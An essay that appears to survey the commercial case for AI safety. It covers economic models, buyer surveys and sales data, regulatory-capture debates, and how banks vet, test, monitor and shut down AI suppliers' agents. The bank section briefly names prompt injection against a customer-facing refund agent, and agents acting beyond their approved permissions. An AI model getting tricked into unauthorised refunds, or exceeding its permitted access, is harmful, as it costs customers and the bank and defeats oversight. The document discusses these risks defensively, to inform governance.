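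The developer has the opposite problem. Suppose $6 million of safety training would save each agency $5 million. The three companies would be $4 million better off if the developer went ahead. But it has to spend the money in stage 1, before it agrees the fees. If it then splits the benefit equally with each agency, it collects $2.5 million from each, or $5 million in all, and loses $1 million. So it doesn't do the training. Together the agencies would pay more to get it, but each negotiates alone, and neither wants to pay for something that also helps its competitor.

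A third agency would bring in another $2.5 million and make the training worthwhile. A developer with thousands of business customers therefore has a strong reason to pay for safety that they all need. However, as long as customers still add training of their own, the developer in Tsoy's model always spends less than would be best for the industry, however many customers it has. It spends somewhat more if customers pay a flat subscription. A charge for each use puts an agency at a disadvantage against its competitors, so the agency loses more than the developer receives.

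Tsoy's model supports the commercial argument by showing how a developer can profit from safety even when accidents cost it nothing directly. But the model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. It has no lemons problem because the agencies know what accidents will cost them. Harm to outsiders matters only if it costs an agency money, through a fine or a scandal. The model also has no race, since nobody gains by releasing a product early, and it assumes that AI won't let one agency drive the others out of business.

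In the main version, the developer isn't liable for accidents and suffers no damage to its own reputation. An appendix covers the case where it is liable. If a regulator moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, safety spending doesn't change, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability encourages safety spending by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages that spending by making AI less profitable for everyone. The first effect is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

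### What a minimum safety rule would do

Tsoy finds that setting a minimum level of safety for the developer's model or for the agencies' finished products does not reduce total safety spending, though a rule for the developer may not increase it. Suppose each agency wants 10 units of safety data in its chatbot. The developer's training provides the equivalent of 4, and the agency adds 6. If a rule makes the developer provide 8, the agency adds only 2 and the total is still 10. The total rises only when the rule requires more than 10. A moderate rule can still save money, because the developer does once what each agency would otherwise do separately.

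A rule for the finished product works more directly. If it requires 12 units, the agencies have to reach 12, and the developer spends at least as much as before. Bank supervision resembles this kind of rule, so Tsoy's result shows one way a duty that binds only the bank could make its supplier more careful.

Strict rules reduce profits under both approaches. The agencies may decide that AI is no longer worth using, and the developer may leave the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise safety spending and reduce profits. Subsidies for safety training raise both safety spending and profits, but taxpayers have to fund them. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can check compliance perfectly, though even developers have trouble measuring how safe their models are.

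Economists disagree about whether rules harm safety spending. Tsoy cites an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari in which a weak safety rule backfires, and attributes the difference to its simpler treatment of costs and to the absence of competition and bargaining.

### Whether better information would be enough

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) are more hopeful in *AI Governance through Markets*. They think uncertainty about risk is keeping large companies from adopting AI, so developers that can show their products are safe should win more business. Their main proposal is standardised disclosure, in which every developer would report the same measurements in the same form, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave and the computing power devoted to safety work each quarter. Buyers could then compare developers on safety as easily as they now compare scores on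 tests of ability.

Independent auditors would check the reports. Tomei and colleagues describe how Zoom, the video-calling company, faced questions about weak encryption when its use surged during the pandemic. It hired outside security firms to examine its systems and later introduced end-to-end encryption, which keeps even the company from listening to calls. Large buyers could also write safety standards into their contracts. The American military, with a budget of $916 billion a year, already does this with its suppliers. (Tomei and colleagues count insurance as another remedy.)

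Their case for information rests on a formula for what an uncertain investment is worth to a buyer:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X).

A buyer values a product at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the return it expects on average, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. A bank might expect to earn $10 million from either of two AI models, but the return could vary by $4 million with a model it knows little about and by $2 million with one that an auditor has examined. If λ is 1, the models are worth $6 million and $8 million to the bank, so it would pay up to $2 million more for the audited model.

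*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well disclosure works. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could answer for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants with no information about the systems used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing each system's accuracy score improved participants' choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, although it helped less when most systems were bad. Participants who also saw how good each system's training data was avoided the bad systems, but used AI for only about 58% of decisions even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. A bank's risk department would probably study the disclosures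 more carefully than people working through short tasks.

The participants could trust the scores because the researchers supplied them. Real developers prefer to publish good results and leave out bad ones, so Erlei and colleagues think voluntary disclosure has limited value. Tomei and colleagues want common standards partly to prevent a similar problem, which they call "safety washing". They would ask less of small developers than of large ones because they worry about the cost to small companies. In research they cite, tripling the cost of compliance took a start-up from a 13% profit margin to a 7% loss.

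Good information would help most with the lemons problem, and it could also slow the race. Developers that can see each other's testing have less reason to fear that a competitor is secretly rushing, which is partly why Askell and colleagues recommend more openness. Harm to outsiders would remain a problem. Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) in their formula measures private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone adds it. The audited model in the example is worth $2 million more because the bank faces less uncertainty, and the figure would be the same even if the auditor had found that criminals could use the model to attack hospitals.

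Governments could refuse to buy from AI developers that endanger the public, and they have reasons to do so that a bank doesn't. But a powerful public buyer can also press a developer to loosen limits on the use of its models, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they want disclosure and auditing to work alongside regulation.

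## The case that capability and price decide, whatever buyers say about danger

Supporters and critics of the commercial argument disagree about whether buyers can recognise a safe AI model, but both assume that a buyer who recognised one would pay more for it. People who study sales figures often conclude instead that businesses buy the model that does the job best, or the cheapest one that does it well enough. Businesses deal with the dangers afterwards, for example by having staff check the model's work or by limiting what an agent can reach. On this view, buyers may be sincere when they tell a salesperson that they care about safety, but safety doesn't decide the purchase.

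### Better at coding

Kahn's article is about safety helping Anthropic's sales, but most of the buyers in it talk about what Claude can do. Figma, which makes design software, had built many of its first AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps. David Kossnick, its head of AI products, said this was because "Anthropic's code generation was consistently impressive". Figma still uses OpenAI and Google for other features. IBM liked Claude's skill with old programming languages such as COBOL, which many banks' mainframes still run on. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, turned to Claude for parts of its office software after finding it better at spreadsheets and presentations.

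The drug company Novo Nordisk is closer to a regulated buyer, since it must answer to regulators for its clinical trials. It compared many models and built a system around Claude that compiles a trial report in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. Safety may have counted in that comparison, but saving about three months per report would probably have outweighed any modest difference in reputation for safety.

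Buyers' stated motives are less consistent. In a survey of 150 technical decision-makers for Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), 11% had changed supplier in the past year. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, 61% gave performance as a reason to switch, 36% price, and 22% security and compliance. Eight months earlier, in a Menlo survey quoted by Willison (2024), security and safety came first with 46%, just ahead of price and performance. Either buyers changed their minds quickly or the ranking depends heavily on who answers and how Menlo words the question.

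Payment records avoid that problem. Ramp, a corporate card provider, can see which AI developers its business customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. This supports the coding explanation for the market as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about hospitals and law firms, because 1% of businesses supply 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

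### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Kahn writes that most businesses will pay more for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential work. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, shows why that can be sensible. Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, starts with what an AI agent charges for one attempt at a typical office task. At list prices in July 2026, an attempt cost 60 cents with Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.6 cents with Meta's Muse Spark. But a failed attempt also takes up the time of whoever has to put it right, which he values at $17, or about ten minutes of work. So

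cost of a finished task = (price of an attempt + cost of a failure × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success.

Dividing by the chance of success accounts for repeated attempts, since a model that succeeds 75% of the time needs 1.33 attempts on average. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time, a finished task costs (0.60 + 17 × 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = $2.56. If Muse Spark succeeds 75% of the time, it costs (0.126 + 17 × 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = $5.83, more than twice as much.

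Rolfes adds that a wrong answer can cost hundreds of dollars if it reaches a customer or a regulator. The table applies his formula to his figure of $17 and to an invented figure of $300 for a bank.

| Model and chance of success | Cost per task if a failure costs $17 | Cost per task if a failure costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 90% | $2.56 | $34.00 |
| Muse Spark, 75% | $5.83 | $100.17 |
| Muse Spark, 85% | $3.15 | $53.09 |
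| Muse Spark, 89% | $2.24 | $37.22 |

When Muse Spark is only one point behind, it is the better buy for the first company but the worse one for the bank. So a regulated buyer can have good reason to pay for a difference that other customers ignore. The bank can also reduce its $300 by having someone check the work before sending it out, and the better those checks are, the less it needs the more expensive model. Harm to outsiders affects the calculation only if it costs the buyer money.

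Rolfes assumes the success rates rather than measuring them. He also treats each attempt as independent, though he thinks a model that misreads a task once will tend to misread it again. That would make the less reliable model an even worse buy.

### When models become alike

If the gap in reliability closes, price should decide which model buyers choose. Anthropic told investors that the "degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents. IBM already mixes suppliers because of price. Its chief commercial officer, Rob Thomas, told Kahn that IBM's programming tool would disappoint users without Claude, but that if IBM had built it on Claude alone, "we'd probably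 miss the mark on price."

Rolfes gave a 70% chance that Anthropic would hold its prices. He wrote that a cut of 15% or more to Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship prices before the end of August would mean a real price war. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* describes large customers as having the upper hand in contract negotiations, so they are in a good position to ask for further cuts.

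Still, the cheapest models haven't taken over. The most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in Ramp's October data, slightly more than the month before. Price may also matter less to professionals than to software companies, whose agents run up large bills. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Many lawyers charge more than that for half an hour, so a law firm has little to gain by accepting a worse model to save money. It might also turn down a more dangerous model at little expense if the safer one were just as good.

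### Where capability and safety overlap

VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* attributes Claude's lead to being more predictable than its rivals, not smarter. This still fits the capability view, because Rolfes's formula rewards predictable answers. An Anthropic salesperson could credit a sale to safety and Rolfes could credit the same sale to value, and neither would be wrong. They would disagree only about properties that don't help with the buyer's own work, such as refusing to help a stranger plan an attack.

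The two explanations would be easier to separate if a developer kept its reputation for safety while its products fell behind. Something like this happened in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45%, from 145% in the second. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If that is right, Anthropic's reputation didn't protect it from a competitor with better models. But thezvi also mentions data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable, and some people blame a seasonal dip. The retention issues would have put off regulated buyers most, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown among them was due to quality.

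### Warnings as advertising

If buyers mainly want capability, a warning can help sell the product. A developer that says publicly that its model could break into a bank's computers is also telling the bank that the model is very good with computers. Customers kept asking for Anthropic's Mythos models after the company held them back as too dangerous. That fits this account, but customers who had only seen good test results would have asked too.

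Other critics think the warnings are meant to influence laws more than sales. They usually allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. On this theory, Anthropic frightens the public into supporting rules that it can easily follow but smaller competitors can't afford. Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

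In remarks from May 2025 quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called loss of control over AI and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. By August 2026 he was calling a plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle offices known for their queues. In October he objected to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the largest developers, but expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually.

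Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks the government should regulate AI but shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the big developers' proposals amount to self-regulation (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Sacks's fear that rules will be too heavy and Hiltzik's fear that they will be too light could both be justified if the rules were easy for large companies to meet and expensive for small ones.

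Anthropic could benefit from its warnings even if they were all true, so evidence of a motive doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated. Anthropic also doesn't always act as if talk of danger helps sales. The risk section of its prospectus runs to 93 pages, but thezvi complains that the company plays down the danger there and tries to sound as normal as possible. However, investors are a different audience from software buyers, and lawyers heavily influence how a prospectus reads.

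### Warnings as a deterrent

The opposite worry is that talk of danger puts people off AI altogether. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares Anthropic with the airlines, which learned to keep safety out of their advertising. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by advertising its security after a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said this convinced the whole industry to give up the word "safe".

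Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake, because a company that keeps presenting itself as the safe one implies that AI is unsafe. One of Anthropic's television advertisements opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he first thought it was satire.

But Gioino also writes that engineers, safety researchers, investors and business buyers took the warnings as a sign of diligence. She thinks they alarmed the general public instead. Her article is therefore poor evidence that the warnings reduced Anthropic's sales to banks. The airline comparison also fits consumers better than banks, since a passenger choosing a flight has no risk department to look into the airline's maintenance.

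Dario Amodei disputes even the claim that chief executives' talk of risk makes the public distrust AI. In a post on X, he wrote that people distrust it because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. If he is right, trust should rise when the cures arrive, even if he keeps giving warnings, but nobody can test that yet. Distrust and use are rising together, which may matter more for sales. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as more of them used it.

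### Opposite predictions

Business sales look more as if warnings work as advertising for the developer that warns most than as if they frighten businesses away from AI. Over a year in which Anthropic warned loudly, the number of customers bringing it at least $100,000 a year grew about twelvefold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's business customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8%, while OpenAI's share ended the year where it started. These figures make it unlikely that warnings seriously damaged business demand, but they don't show that the warnings helped, because Claude also improved a great deal that year.

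Each claim could be true of a different audience, perhaps even within one bank, where a warning about hacking might impress the engineers and worry the head of compliance. Public fear could also affect business sales indirectly, if a bank's customers objected to its use of AI or voters demanded laws that made AI more expensive to use.

Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful developer could therefore lose sales because of a careless competitor, which gives it an honest reason to want rules that bind its competitors. Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing that motive from regulatory capture.

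### Four questions

The three views of the commercial argument differ in their answers to four questions.

1. **Can buyers judge a supplier's safety?** Anthropic's founders think customers can see enough of it to reward it. Critics such as Askell and colleagues expect buyers to miss rare and hidden dangers. On the capability view, buyers only need to know how well the model does their own work, and can add their own controls.
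2. **Does perceived danger reduce purchases?** If customers reward safety, they should leave a supplier that comes to look dangerous. If capability and price decide, most will stay, or come back as soon as the product is good enough. The critics expect customers to leave over harm to themselves but not over harm to outsiders.
3. **Does the cost of harm reach developers?** Lawsuits, contracts and insurance could make a developer careful even if every customer cared only about coding. If the cost stays with buyers or victims, the developer has much less to lose.
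4. **Do developers respond in substance?** A developer under pressure to be safe could test its models more thoroughly and hold back the dangerous ones. It could also hire a better marketing department, which would be cheaper and might satisfy the same customers.

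## How banks check an AI supplier

Banks are better placed than most buyers to judge a supplier, because their supervisors have long expected them to investigate the companies they depend on. This is called third-party risk management, and it applies to AI much as it does to cloud storage or payment software. The bank checks the supplier before signing, writes protections into the contract and monitors the supplier until the relationship ends.

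### The rules that make a bank answer for its supplier

In the United States, the procedure comes from the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023), published in the Federal Register. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it jointly. The five stages are planning, due diligence (investigating the supplier), contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. A bank keeps all its legal duties when it hands work to a supplier.

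In September 2026 the regulators, joined by the regulator of credit unions, proposed a replacement for the guidance. According to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), they believe the guidance turned into a checklist, led to heavy checks on suppliers that posed little risk, and discouraged banks from using newer companies. Under the new version, a bank would start by assessing the risk of each relationship, and examiners would give weight to its reasonable judgments. Departing from the guidance would not by itself count against the bank.

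In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), generative AI and cloud companies discussed the future of the checks with banks and with current and former regulators. The public can comment on the proposal until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and the 2023 guidance applies until the regulators adopt a final version.

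Banks also follow guidance on model risk management, which covers how they test, approve and monitor the models they use to make decisions, such as a formula that estimates whether a borrower will repay. From 2011 the main text was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7, which regulators replaced in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new text leaves out generative AI, such as a chatbot that talks to loan applicants, and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds that the guidance generally doesn't apply to banks with assets of $30 billion or less, unless they are heavily exposed to model risk.

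This guidance leaves out generative AI, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to it. The regulators promised to ask banks about their use of AI, but no such request appears among the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) up to 13 November.

The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents on 4 November. The framework uses the US government's new official term for AI, "Super Intelligence". It covers 16 topics, including human oversight, testing, cybersecurity and suppliers. The OCC presents all 16 as topics an examiner may consider, not as new requirements.

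This American guidance is therefore fairly soft, and a bank that buys a carelessly made AI product has more to fear from the underlying laws. If a chatbot quotes the wrong fee, the bank may have misled a customer, whatever the supplier promised. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that under the proposal banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated work. Regulators also keep the power to act against unsafe practices, though its effect depends on how often they use it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged them to reverse recent limits on examiners' enforcement powers, which she thinks leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

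The European Union has a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology from a supplier. Its contracts for important functions must include rights to inspect the supplier and a workable way to leave, and before signing it must consider whether it is becoming too dependent on one company. EU authorities can also oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. They have published their first list of these suppliers, according to Escode's *The UK Critical Third Party (CTP) Regime*.

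Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) says that oversight covers only the services the financial sector depends on, and that banks must still manage the risks from their own suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but a bank that uses Claude through Amazon depends on a listed company.

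Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI in October 2026. Banks and insurers there remain accountable for AI that another company built or runs. They should get enough assurance from the supplier that the product suits its purpose, and add their own controls where that assurance falls short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). The part on suppliers doesn't apply until October 2028.

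### One purchase, from risk rating to contract

Imagine a large American bank that wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages about their accounts and refund disputed charges of up to $50. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a model from a big AI developer.

The bank first rates how risky its use of the AI would be. The OCC suggests stricter controls where failure could have worse consequences, however simple or advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or money.

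The OCC lists an agent that initiates messages to customers as an example of Tier 2 and real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The hypothetical agent would probably start in Tier 2, but its power to give refunds unsupervised could move it to Tier 1. The purchase can end here if the rating exceeds the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk its board is willing to accept.

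A bank that still wants the product can limit what it does. It could let the agent answer questions and leave refunds to staff, which is close to an example in Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). This solves the bank's problem without the developer changing anything. Some low-risk uses also need only light checks. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that Singapore's guidelines allow basic policies, such as a ban on entering clients' information, for uses like proofreading emails and summarising meetings. A developer can therefore sell a good deal of AI to banks without facing the strictest checks.

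Next, the bank does due diligence on the refund agent. It will want to know which model the agent uses, where customers' messages go, what happens when the model behaves unexpectedly, and how far anyone can explain its answers. A supplier that refuses to answer can lose the sale. Under the proposed American guidance, if a supplier won't provide information that the bank reasonably needs, what the bank learns from other sources may not be enough to bring the relationship within its risk appetite. This gives developers a reason to be open, at least about what banks ask.

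The problem in this example is that the bank has no contract with the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the OCC's concern extends to AI inside another company's product, and that the bank is responsible for that AI even if it doesn't know it is there. But under the September proposal, regulators would not presume that a bank should oversee its suppliers' suppliers directly. The bank could instead look at how well the software company manages its own suppliers. This would spare the developer from answering similar questionnaires from hundreds of banks. It also means the people who question the developer may work for a software company that badly wants to sell the agent.

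Security staff then look for ways to attack the agent. Prompt injection is an obvious danger, because any customer can write to the agent. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) warns that conventional reviews can miss such risks, partly because suppliers add AI features or change the underlying model after the bank's review. The usual remedies are to give the agent as little access as possible and limit how many actions it can take in a given time.

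Data handling can also stop a purchase at this point, as Anthropic's 30-day logs did for many regulated companies.

The contract turns the answers into promises. For AI, the terms usually worth adding deal with:

- whether the supplier may train models on the bank's data
- the bank's right to inspect records or have an auditor do it
- how soon the supplier must report an incident
- notice before the supplier changes the model or its functions
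- what help the bank gets if it leaves.

Mayer Brown advises banks to write down what an agent may and may not do in testable terms, such as "the agent may refund one charge of up to $50 per customer per month" rather than "the agent will act responsibly." The supplier should also report any action outside those limits, even if it did no harm. The contract also settles who pays for a failure.

If a supplier refuses a contract term, the bank's options depend on where it is. DORA bars an EU bank from signing a contract for an important function without the required terms. The American proposal names no contract terms that every bank should have, and the regulators accept that some risks will remain, including when a bank lacks the bargaining power to negotiate them away, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). An American bank could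 therefore sign a weaker contract and record why it accepted the risk.

### Testing, approval and monitoring

Before launch, the bank tests the agent on the bank's own material. Testers attack it, ask it awkward questions, and sometimes use a second AI model to grade the answers. They look especially for invented fees and interest rates, which can break consumer law. If the agent fails too often, the bank sends it back to the supplier or rejects it.

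These tests are good at finding common mistakes and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose the bank tests the agent on 3,000 conversations, and the agent makes a serious mistake in each conversation with probability p. The chance that the test reveals at least one such mistake is

1 − (1 − p)^3000.

If customers then have 2 million conversations a year with the agent, the results look like this:

| How often the agent makes a serious mistake | Chance that the test reveals one | Mistakes in a year |
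|---|---|---|
| 1 conversation in 1,000 | 95% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 20 |

Testers can improve these odds by concentrating on situations where the agent is likely to fail. But the results describe one version of the model and may no longer be a good guide after the developer updates it, which is why banks want notice of changes. Ordinary software also changes, but a small update doesn't usually alter how it answers every customer.

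Somebody then has to approve the launch. The OCC suggests that banks name an accountable executive and keep a list of every AI use, with its owner, supplier and permissions. The approver can refuse if the remaining risk is too high or the safeguards exist only on paper. Human review is a common example of a safeguard that exists only on paper. Greenberg Traurig notes that reviewers need the time and authority to reject an action, so an employee who has to approve 500 refunds an hour provides little protection.

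After launch, the bank tracks errors, complaints and changes to the model. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may count any action outside the agent's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may monitor for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as for average performance. Monitoring makes up for some of the weakness of testing, since a bank can learn far more from 2 million real conversations than from 3,000 trial ones, but customers may be harmed by errors that testing missed.

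The bank also has to be able to stop an agent that is still running but doing the wrong thing, which a plan for power cuts doesn't cover. It needs a way to shut the agent off, staff who can take over the messages, and a method for finding and repaying every affected customer. A developer can lose a bank's business long after the sale. In Singapore, a bank that can't reduce the risk of a supplier's AI to a level it accepts should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026).

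### What supervisors asked in 2026

Banks face pressure from examiners' private questions as well as from rules and published frameworks. According to a Reuters report that CNA published on 12 June 2026, American examiners asked banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and to show who had the authority to switch a system off. The report was based on people familiar with the discussions, one of whom said AI now came up in every examination.

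Examiners asked many of their questions about suppliers, including how banks made sure that vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' own standards, and whether a bank could leave a vendor after a safety breach. Another concern was that an AI system might combine information from different places to infer things it had no permission to access.

By October the questions were more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that the three American regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and whether they used AI agents to defend against cyberattacks. They also asked what limits banks put on agents, whether anyone could trace an agent's decisions afterwards, and how to shut one down. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

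European supervisors were more worried about recovery. In July the European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks, including better backups. British supervisors encouraged the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, an expensive approach in which a bank keeps a wholly separate second system that can take over if attackers get into the main one. Euro zone banks also had to map their AI suppliers and show that they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and some firms had significant gaps.

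Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are probably reliable about the direction of supervision because they agree with the framework the OCC published in November. An examiner's question can strongly influence a bank even without a rule behind it. A bank that has to explain how it would trace an agent's decisions will ask the supplier for records, and will find it hard to justify using a supplier that has none. Mayer Brown similarly tells AI companies that banks may judge their contracts by what examiners want to see.

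### What the process can see

This process is a serious test for harm to the buyer. A bank that follows it would probably find out if a supplier leaks data or sells an agent that anyone can trick into giving refunds, and it would at least be prepared for a failure it didn't foresee.

It also addresses some risks that a single bank would ignore, such as many banks failing together because they share a model. Mayer Brown reads the OCC's framework as covering harm to customers, counterparties, markets and critical operations as well as to the bank itself. This wider scope corrects part of the externality that banks impose on one another.

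Bank checks do much less for people outside the financial system, mainly because a bank rates each use of a model rather than the model itself. If one bank uses a model to draft internal memos and another uses the same model to make credit decisions, the first use gets a light check and the second a severe one, though the model would be equally useful to a stranger planning a cyberattack. The developer could greatly improve its defences against that stranger without changing either bank's rating. Rating uses makes sense because a bank is responsible for what it does with a model, not for what everyone else does. But these ratings don't cover how the developer handles catastrophic risk, and none of the OCC's 16 topics is devoted to it.

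Some published frameworks go further. The *Generative AI Profile*, which the American standards institute NIST issued in 2024, lists easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the main risks of generative AI. NIST wrote it for organisations of every kind, and a bank can use it to write questions for suppliers. In Singapore, 24 banks, insurers and other companies produced their own risk toolkit, which includes AI agents, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The American banks that helped Anthropic redesign its logging system accepted software that looks for attempts to make biological weapons, though Anthropic had raised the subject.

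A bank could also ask about catastrophic risk, including how dangerous the developer thinks its models are, because a government might order a model off the market and interrupt the service, as happened to Anthropic's in the summer of 2026. The bank could easily include the question in its exit plan. But having another model ready would protect the bank just as well, and the answer would then matter less.

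American examiners are also unlikely to press banks about a supplier's image. In April 2026 the OCC adopted a rule titled "Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators", and in June it issued a bulletin on removing references to reputation risk from bank supervision. A bank can still decide that a notorious supplier would embarrass it, but an examiner who criticised the choice would need another reason, such as a threat to the bank's operations or finances. This removes one way that a developer seen as safe might have won business from a competitor with a bad reputation.

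### Why banks keep several suppliers

OpenAI's share of AI uses at the 50 largest banks fell from half to a third in about a year. Evident's co-founder, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, told Computer Weekly that she saw this as "natural diversification" and that bankers had told her they were impressed by what Anthropic and Google were delivering. She didn't mention safety. Evident counts uses, not spending, so OpenAI could have sold more to banks over the same period while its share fell.

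Using more than one AI supplier makes sense for a bank even if every supplier is excellent. With a second supplier, the bank can keep working through an outage, show examiners an exit plan, and negotiate from a stronger position. Suppose an AI agent saves a bank $10 million a year, and replacing its supplier would take nine months of checks and rebuilding. Leaving would cost the bank $7.5 million in lost savings, so the supplier could worsen its terms by nearly that much before the bank had a financial reason to leave. If another supplier has already passed the checks and switching takes one month, leaving would cost about $830,000.

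Bank supervision makes it easier for banks to leave an AI supplier, which is one of its more valuable effects for the commercial argument. A developer has much more reason to listen to a bank's complaints about safety or price if the bank can leave within a month.

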